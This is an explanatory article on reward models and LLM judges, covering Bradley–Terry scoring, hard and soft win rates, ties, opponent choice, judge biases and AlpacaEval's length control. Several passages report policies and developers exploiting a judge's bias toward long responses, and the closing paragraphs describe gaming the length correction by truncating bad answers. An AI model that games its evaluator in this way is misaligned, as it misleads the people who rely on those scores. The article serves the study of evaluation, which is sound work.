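# Reward models as judges of language model responses: win rates, agreement with human raters, and over-optimisation

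## How a reward model turns responses into a win rate

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on preferences, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person or an AI system picked as better. They then use the reward model to train language models to produce responses that score highly, and to evaluate language models against each other. To compare two language models, they score both models' responses to a set of prompts. The first model's win rate against the second is the share of prompts on which its response scores higher.

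A language model prompted to compare two responses can do the same job as a reward model, and "judge" refers to either. The language model being evaluated or trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and its responses are compared with those of a reference model. A judged win rate comes from a judge's comparisons, and a human win rate comes from human raters' comparisons. People usually want the human win rate but can usually afford only the judged one. Researchers disagree about how useful the judged win rate is. Some hold that win rate is the right measure of a model trained on preferences. Others think the judge is biased and needs correction. A third group argues that the judged win rate stops measuring quality once anyone uses the judge to train or select a model.

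Automatic scoring of generated text is older than reward models. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces it to translation and summarisation systems that researchers trained directly on word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. Some of those systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Researchers introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 for games and robotics, a 2018 essay proposed dedicated reward models, and by 2020 a team at OpenAI had applied RLHF to summaries. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, and criticises the two research communities for rarely citing each other's work. Citations between the fields make up fewer than 10% of the total.

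### From preference pairs to scores

OpenAI's work provides a simple example of the procedure. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected several summaries of each Reddit post: the one written by the post's author and others from the model in training, its initial version and other baselines. Paid labellers compared the summaries in pairs and picked the better one. The released dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers added a linear layer to a language model that could already summarise. This layer outputs one number, a weighted sum of the network's internal values.

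The Bradley–Terry model connects that number to the labellers' choices. It is a formula for paired comparisons that Zermelo first proposed in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, according to the short history in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026). Each item has a strength, and the probability of a win depends only on the gap between two strengths. For a prompt x and responses y and z with scores r(x, y) and r(x, z):

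P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, so the loss is greatest for confident mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that developers mostly make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and mostly discard any record of how strongly a rater preferred the winner. Meta's Llama 2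 team did use that record, to set a margin by which the chosen score should exceed the rejected one. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after the improvements diminished with scale.

The formula makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, an example from Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025). It also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems the right level of trust. The classical statistical theory does not carry over cleanly either, because it concerns a set of players with one strength each, whereas a reward model must score every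 possible prompt and response with one network. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that existing theorems do not directly cover that case.

### Why the scores have no fixed zero

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The network therefore learns from the comparisons which of two responses to one prompt is better, and by how much, but not whether a 3.1 on a cooking question is better than a 2.4 on a tax question.

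After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. This zero is a convention, so a positive score means only that a summary scored above that average. A win rate doesn't depend on the choice of zero, because it compares two responses to the same prompt and the arbitrary constant cancels. The constant also cancels in the mean difference between two models' scores, provided that both models answered the same prompts.

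### Scalar, pairwise and generative judges

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, tabulates what judges read and what they produce as separate properties. A pointwise judge reads one response at a time, while a pairwise judge reads both together. A discriminative judge outputs only numbers, while a generative one uses the language model's ability to produce text. The scalar reward model described so far is pointwise and discriminative. Using it to compare many models takes little compute, because it scores each response once and any two scores can then be compared by subtraction. Its hard verdicts on a prompt also can't form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the scores are ordered.

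For their experiments, Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model as a pairwise judge. The model reads a prompt and two candidate responses, labelled A and B, and completes a sentence with the letter of the better one. The probability it gives each letter is the preference probability. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results to cancel out any bias towards the response that comes first.

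The most common generative judge is a general-purpose language model with no special training. An evaluator gives it the prompt, the two responses and instructions. The instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, ask for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tell the model to ignore the order and length of the responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists common additions: a high-quality reference answer, a few example pairs with correct verdicts, or a rubric of criteria. Evaluators can also ask the model for an absolute score on one response. A generative judge can give reasons, whereas a discriminative model gives a single opaque number, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts as a weakness.

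Sources disagree on whether generative judges or ordinary reward models rank responses better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says generative judges do worse on the usual benchmarks. *RRC* (August 2026) reports that they rank responses significantly better when both kinds of model are trained on the same preference data. However, most of that advantage disappears when their output has to serve as a score in reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that a generative judge learns to express comparisons, and the probability of its verdict word is only a stand-in for a score. Both sources could be right about ranking, since *RRC* holds the training data fixed and the textbook's general remark does not.

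### Hard and soft win rates

Let y be the policy's response to prompt x and z the reference model's. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, count a win whenever y has the higher score:

hard win rate = average of 1[r(x, y) > r(x, z)]

The bracket is worth 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not, and the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from each model. The size of the gap plays no part. Zhang and Ranganath, who argue that the win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone, define it as an average preference probability. With the Bradley–Terry formula supplying that probability, the result is:

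soft win rate = average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

If the reward model's probabilities are accurate, the soft rate estimates how often a randomly chosen rater would pick the policy's response, and the hard rate estimates the share of prompts on which most raters would pick it. The two rates can differ even with only three prompts, for example when the policy scores slightly higher on two and much lower on the third.

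| Prompt | Score difference | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | −0.87 | 67% | 38% |

The policy is the better model by the hard rate but the worse one by the soft rate and the mean difference. The soft rate and the mean difference can also rank the models differently: differences of +1.5, +1.5 and −4.0 give a soft win rate of 55% and a mean difference of −0.33. This happens because σ caps what any one prompt can contribute to the soft rate, while the mean has no cap. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption a score difference is the log-odds of winning, so one terrible response can outweigh any number of narrow wins in the mean.

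Unlike the hard rate, the soft rate also depends on the scale of the scores. Zhang and Ranganath divided their judge's log-odds by 0.2 to make its preferences stronger, which turns a 60% preference into an 88% one without changing which response is ahead. Two soft win rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge at the same scale.

### Ties and sampling error

A scalar reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, but people and prompted judges often declare ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analyses 1,374,996 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and 20.4% of them are ties.

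The strict inequality in the formula from Mudgal and colleagues gives a tie no credit, so a model that tied with its opponent on every prompt would have a win rate of zero. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie as half a win, so the two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%, and a model facing a copy of itself gets 50%. Arena-style rating systems also score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that a draw in these systems pulls the two models' ratings together, as if it were evidence that the models are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model has no ties, but the Davidson model extends it with a parameter for them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* favours explicit treatments of this kind over the half-win rule.

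If a judge compares a policy with another model on 500 prompts and the policy wins 290, ties 40 and loses 170, counting each tie as half a win gives the policy a win rate of (290 + 20) / 500, or 62%. Counting ties as losses gives 58%, and discarding them gives 63%.

The standard error depends on how much the individual verdicts vary. Each prompt contributes 1, ½ or 0. The mean is 0.62 and the mean of the squares is (290 + 40 × ¼) / 500 = 0.60, so the variance is 0.60 − 0.62², about 0.216, and the standard deviation is 0.464. Dividing by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 66%. This interval covers only the random variation from sampling prompts and responses. Using more prompts narrows it but does not correct any bias in the judge's verdicts.

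### The choice of reference model

A win rate depends on how strong the opponent is, so 60% against a weak opponent can be a worse result than 45% against a strong one. Stiennon et al. compared model summaries with human-written ones. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times its size without that training 43% of the time. Mudgal et al. and Balashankar et al. compare the optimised model with the same model before optimisation, so 50% is the natural starting point. Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed opponent, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

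Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of fixed opponent matters. Each of five judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making 173,250 comparisons per judge. The researchers then ranked the models again using only the comparisons against a single opponent, taking each of the 22 in turn, and measured agreement with the all-pairs ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, τ was 0.957 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking was far lower throughout, between 0.324 (again with o3) and 0.581. This is better evidence of quality, because the first measure only compares a judge with itself.

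Very strong opponents are poor baselines because many prompts then don't help rank the other models. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't show which of the losing models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models when their verdicts against the opponent differ. With o3 as the opponent, 45% of comparisons were informative, and even the best choice, o3 Mini, reached only 61%. An evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one model beats another on 55% of them, with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total against o3 Mini and 1,372 against o3, but the benchmark has 750. Many small gaps on such leaderboards are therefore within the noise.

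### Optimising against a judge

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop repeats, often for thousands of batches or more. A reward model used this way is called the training judge. Balashankar and colleagues note that the final win rate often comes from a different judge, which is called a held-out judge if it played no part in training or selection.

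KL divergence measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from the starting policy, the model before optimisation. To estimate it, researchers sample many responses from the trained policy, calculate how many times more probable each one is under the trained policy than under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and at 10 nats a typical response is about 22,000 times more probable than it was before training. Training usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Mudgal and colleagues compared policies only at divergences below 10 because, they said, policies beyond that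 point show significant signs of overfitting.

Many papers call the starting policy the "reference model" because the divergence is measured from it, but the same term is also used for the opponent in a win rate. The ambiguity is harmless in the experiments of Mudgal and colleagues, where one model fills both roles. In the summarisation work, the opponent is a human-written summary, while the penalty measures distance from a supervised model. Zhang and Ranganath avoid the ambiguity by calling the opponent the "anchor". Using "reference model" only for the opponent and "starting policy" for the model before optimisation is also enough to avoid it.

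Best-of-n optimises against a judge without any training. The starting policy writes n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of returned responses away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, and 3.2 for n = 64. If no two responses tie, the win rate of best-of-n over the starting policy, as scored by the same judge, depends only on n.

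## The case for the win rate as the main measure

Preference data records only which of two responses a rater liked better. Supporters of the win rate argue that an evaluation built on such data should rely on nothing else, and that only a win rate meets that standard. Zhang and Ranganath state this argument mathematically. They describe a preference dataset as a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses, and the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. The researcher chooses the prompts and the sources, and only the preference probabilities come from the raters.

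### Two requirements for an evaluation

In this framework, an evaluation takes a policy, an opponent, a distribution of prompts and a group of raters, and returns one number. It must have two properties.

Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt and two models that each give one fixed response. The evaluation's score must then rise whenever raters become more likely to prefer the policy's response over the other model's. Without this property, an evaluation could give a high score to a model that always writes the response people like less.

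Prevalence-consistency requires the evaluation of a mixture to be the weighted average of the evaluations of its parts. If a policy behaves like model 1 70% of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its evaluation must equal 0.7 times model 1's plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Each response then counts in proportion to how often the model writes it.

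Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation has both properties if and only if it takes this form:

h-win rate = average of h(P(y beats z))

The average is over prompts, the policy's responses y and the opponent's responses z, and h is any strictly increasing function. The evaluation takes this form because every policy is a mixture of policies that always give one fixed response, and prompts and opponents can be split up in the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore makes any evaluation a weighted average over cases with one prompt, one y and one z, and preference-consistency makes the value of each case an increasing function of the preference probability.

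Setting h(p) = p gives the soft win rate, but the theorem allows other choices of h, and two choices can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. The theorem also does not rule out measures that use other information, such as a test of factual accuracy. A developer might reasonably reject prevalence-consistency because it does not reward variety. A model that tells a hundred different jokes scores the same as one that repeats a single joke of equal appeal.

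### Why ranking accuracy and the mean score fall short

Some developers evaluate a policy by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one in a fixed set of preference pairs. This measure violates prevalence-consistency, because the policy might almost never write either response. It could order 90% of the pairs correctly and still nearly always write something worse than both responses. Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier experiments in which ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate.

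The mean score is harder to reject. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other, so averaging the log-odds gives the policy's mean score minus the opponent's. For a fixed opponent, the mean score is therefore an h-win rate with log-odds as h, plus a constant. This holds only if the formula describes the raters' preferences, which it can't do if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

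Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, object to the mean on other grounds. They assume that people always prefer the response with the higher true reward. Comparisons then show only the order of the responses, not the distances between them, so any transformation of the scores that keeps the order fits the data equally well. Such a transformation can change which policy has the higher mean, but it leaves the win rate unchanged. For example, if a policy scores 1, 1 and 5 on three prompts and its opponent scores 2 on each, the policy has the higher mean, 2.33 against 2. If every score is replaced by its natural logarithm, the opponent has the higher mean, 0.69 against 0.54. The policy wins one prompt in three on both scales.

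These two arguments support different win rates. The rescaling argument supports the hard rate, which ignores the distances between scores. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem rules out the hard rate as a summary of varied human preferences, because the hard rate counts a 51% preference and a 99% preference equally and so does not strictly increase with the preference probability. The soft rate meets the theorem's condition, but stretching the scores changes it. An evaluator should report the hard rate if they trust only the judge's ordering of responses, but has reason to report the soft rate if they also trust its probabilities.

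### Why let a learned judge decide

Neither argument requires an automated judge. The reasons for using one are practical, and the most obvious is cost. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions in *AlpacaFarm*. Their automated judges cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, or just under $10 for the same job. The judges agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%).

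Win rates judged by a reward model are also quicker to obtain and easier to reproduce than votes from a crowd. A team that trains many versions of a model can't wait for thousands of visitors to vote on each one. Another laboratory can also repeat the comparison later with the same prompts, opponent and judge, but it can't gather the same crowd again.

Supporters rely most on evidence that a judge's rankings are similar to human ones. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the developers' claimed figures for three well-known benchmarks.

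| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Judge | Claimed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 805 | Davinci003 | 13 prompted judges | 0.98 (11 systems) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 (38 models) |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 (20 models) |

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for research on learning from feedback. Dubois, Li and colleagues wanted prompts like those that visitors had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. They could not release the originals, so they combined five public test sets. Win rates on the combined set correlated closely with those on 200 real demo requests (r² = 0.97). They compared each model's responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, partly because it performed about as well as the models they were training. AlpacaFarm's 13 judges differ in underlying model, prompt wording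 and worked examples, to imitate disagreement between people.

The correlation of 0.98 depends on training as well as judging, because for each training method the team compared a model trained and judged with simulated feedback to one trained and judged with human feedback. Four other systems allow a cleaner check of the judges, because people and judges evaluated the same model. The judges gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79% and people gave it 70%. The figures were 61% and 53% for ChatGPT, 24% and 33% for the older Davinci001, and 11% and 7% for the untuned LLaMA 7B. The judges ranked these four systems in the same order as people did but missed the human win rates by up to 9 percentage points, so a high rank correlation does not guarantee an accurate win rate.

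AlpacaEval began as a development tool for the same project and grew into a public leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe its second version in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The judge reads both responses in random order and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is a soft win rate. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's, which rose to 0.98 after a correction for response length. When they reran the evaluation of five models with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, the models stayed in the same order.

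**Arena-Hard** uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The team dropped low-scoring prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the two responses on a five-point scale, once in each order. Evaluating one model costs about $20.

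Prompt selection made a large difference. When the team applied the same procedure to WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the correlation with human votes was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for 250 prompts picked at random from that collection. On the original benchmark, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge raised the correlation to 0.95, while using Claude 3 Opus lowered it to 0.77 and Llama 3 70B to 0.71. The 98.6% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a separate comparison, in which the team removed the influence of length and formatting from both the judge's verdicts and the human votes.

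Other researchers have found weaker correlations. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.86 for Arena-Hard on nine models. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports only 0.30 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on another set of models. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. AlpacaEval's leaderboard runs from models that win 2% of comparisons to models that win 50%, and almost any sensible judge can order models that far apart. Developers more often need to compare two models of similar quality, and a correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence that a judge can do that.

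### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The leaderboard based on human votes has kept up with new models better than the automated ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to its search leaderboard and Muse Spark 1.3 to its text leaderboard in October 2026. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu, reports that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard last changed in December 2024. It also reports that the project added an optional GPT-4.1 judge in August 2025, whose results are not comparable with the published ones. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, still uses a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as its default judge for AlpacaEval.

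The original Arena-Hard is in a similar position. A database from the Stanford AIMS Lab holds results for 72 models, of which o1-mini and o1-preview, both from September 2024, score highest. Researchers still use the second version, including Don-Yehiya and colleagues in their 2026 study of opponents.

The high correlations therefore describe models from 2023 and 2024, most of them weaker than the judge or about as strong. Dubois, Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes a judge much more powerful than the models under study, and that developers of state-of-the-art models won't have one. AlpacaEval's developers also advise in its documentation against replacing human evaluation with it in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

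### Whose preferences the theorem concerns

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem takes the preference probabilities as given by the raters. A learned judge supplies estimates of them. Write P for the raters' probability and Q for the judge's. With soft win rates, the gap between the two measurements is:

judged win rate − human win rate = average of (Q(y beats z) − P(y beats z))

The theorem applies to Q as well as P, so the judged win rate is a sound summary of the judge's preferences. Whether it is also a sound summary of people's preferences depends on the judge's average error, which the theorem does not cover. Errors that favour the policy on some prompts and its opponent on others cancel out, but errors that consistently favour one model's style do not. Because of prevalence-consistency, this average is over the responses the policy writes, so if training shifts the policy towards responses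 that the judge overrates, the gap between the judged and human win rates grows even though the judge has not changed.

Human votes are also an imperfect standard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Even a perfect estimate of the human win rate would reproduce that tendency.

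### How the opponent can decide the ranking

The theorem leaves the choice of opponent to the evaluator. Zhang and Ranganath show that this choice is harmless in one respect: if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the best possible policy is the same whatever the opponent. Real models are not the best possible policy, though, and their ranking can depend entirely on the opponent. Suppose a reward model gives three models these scores:

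| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3, so each wins one pairing by 67% to 33%. The ranking therefore depends on the fixed opponent. C comes first and B last against A, A comes first and C last against B, and B comes first and A last against C. The soft win rate gives the same cycle, with each winner on 53%. All three models have a mean score of 2, so they tie on that measure.

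The reward model in this example is consistent on every prompt. The cycle appears only when the evaluator counts wins across prompts, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. The mean score can never produce a cycle, which is an advantage over the win rate.

### Cycles in the judges themselves

A judge that reads two responses together can also give intransitive verdicts on a single prompt, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's prompts, using four groups of three models. The models were close in quality in some groups and far apart in others. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on the group, and the rate was highest for three models of similar quality. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%.

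Much of this intransitivity comes from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. On over 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. GPT-4 Turbo showed some intransitivity even where the swap didn't change its verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more intransitive verdicts, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that step-by-step reasoning increased intransitivity, although it made the judge more accurate. The paper notes that human preferences can be intransitive too, so a fully transitive judge would not necessarily reflect them more faithfully.

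Averaging removes most of the contradictions. Xu and colleagues compared all pairs of 20 models, with each pair in both orders, and found no case where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A overall. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but against Claude 3 Opus GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons and GPT-4o won 68%. Small discrepancies like this are enough to change the order of closely matched models. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

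Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into one rating per model. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.81 to 0.85, or from 0.95 to 0.96 with the length correction. The gain is modest, and a new model joining 20 others needs 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. Choosing opponents of similar strength cuts that to about five. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes intransitive preferences from the judge's training data.

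A tournament fits within Zhang and Ranganath's framework because a pool of opponents is a mixture of models. But the ranking then depends on which models are in the pool. The three models in the table above tie in a round robin. If A's developer enters a second copy of it, C's average win rate rises to 56% and B's falls to 44%, although no model has changed.

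## The case for treating the judge as a biased instrument

The gap between a judged win rate and the human one is the judge's average error, so an evaluator who can measure that error can subtract it. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests, and one of the main corrections for language model judges comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening by Rogan and Gladen. Some researchers adjust for a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers. Others compare the judge's verdicts with human labels and correct the total error, whatever its causes.

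### How large the biases are

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three recent judges on pairs of answers in which a superficial feature favoured the wrong one. In one set of maths problems, that feature was length. In another, the wrong answer had equations, step headers and labels, while the correct one was plain text. In a third, the wrong answer cited invented studies. To test for order bias, they showed each judge pairs from Chatbot Arena in both orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. Each set had 500 pairs.

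| Judge | Correct despite length | Correct despite formatting | Correct despite fake citations | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 98% | 79% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76% | 91% | 51% | 84% |

The shortfall from 100% in the first three columns is an upper bound on the bias, because a judge would get some of these questions wrong anyway. Formatting rarely misled any of the judges, but invented citations lowered Gemma 4's accuracy to about chance.

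These questions have right answers, though, and a judge that can find the right answer may be less affected by the bias. Most chat requests have no single right answer, and length can have a much larger effect on how they are judged. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's prompts "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate was 23%. Some of that difference could reflect real quality, but the model and its knowledge were the same in both cases.

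Averaging over both orders cancels order bias but none of the others. Yin and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt that can target any bias. One warns the judge about the bias in advance, and the other asks it to criticise its first verdict and then decide again. Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias they tested, by up to 15 percentage points. The warning worked better against fake citations, fixing 62 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, compared with 28 for self-criticism. When self-criticism failed, the model typically recognised that the citation was fake but still classed its verdict as unbiased. Neither method removed all the errors, and both work best when someone describes the bias.

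### Preference for a judge's own outputs

Researchers disagree about how strongly judges favour their own outputs, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections above other models' on average, and the gap was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and a Qwen model rated their own selections significantly lower than others'. But most judges gave high scores to the strong models' selections and low scores to the weak models', and the weak models gave their own selections low scores too. After an adjustment for quality, no significant self-preference remained on any criterion, although the judges varied a good deal.

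*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of self-preference, using questions that the judge answered wrongly. It compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model. A weak judge will prefer wrong answers from either source, so only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second counts as self-preference.

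Other studies still find self-preference after adjustments. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether judges favour their own outputs only because the text is familiar to them. It compares a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that are equally predictable to the judge, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when the judge favours its own. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for coding problems but only 1.03 for health questions. For coding outputs that the judge identified as its own, it was 1.88.

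The choice of measure can reverse a finding of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, a GPT judge called Terra had the most negative self-bias of any judge when measured in points, at −0.75 on a five-point scale, yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. A strict judge can produce both results by marking its own answers down and everyone else's down further. A lenient judge can seem to strongly favour itself when it is also generous to other models. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral Large as the judge, Mistral Large's own win rate rose from 33% to 46%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's also rose, from 19% to 29%, so most of the increase probably reflects Mistral Large's greater leniency towards all of GPT-4 Turbo's opponents.

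*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, and some of those studies adjusted for quality. There is no single figure for this self-preference that an evaluator could subtract, so the sensible precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the models being compared.

### How length control works

Length is the bias with the best-known statistical adjustment. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

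P(judge prefers the policy) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the policy's general advantage over the reference model. The length difference on the prompt is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer ten times too long gains little over one three times too long. The last term allows for differences between prompts: γ is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this policy. The procedure has four steps:

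1. Fit the regression to all the models on the leaderboard together, to estimate the difficulty γ of each prompt.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change anyone's earlier score.
3. Set the length term to zero and calculate the predicted probability of a win on each prompt.
4. Average these probabilities over the prompts.

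Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the prompt term is zero and the policy's response is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted probability of a win is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the policy is favoured only because its response is longer.

When Dubois and colleagues varied how much detail they asked GPT-4 Turbo for, its win rate ranged from 23% to 64% before the adjustment for length and from 42% to 52% after it. The adjustment also moved an older version of GPT-4 with short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard, as its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. Open-source models trained with human feedback lost the most. One of them, which used a reward model to select the best of 16 responses, fell from 35% to 30%. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models had been exploiting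 the judge's bias toward longer responses.

The correction gave developers a new way to cheat, which was to cut every bad response down to a few characters. The regression then attributed the losses to length and removed them. Doing this to GPT-4's outputs raised the win rate from 4% to 26%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12%, still three times as high as it should have been.

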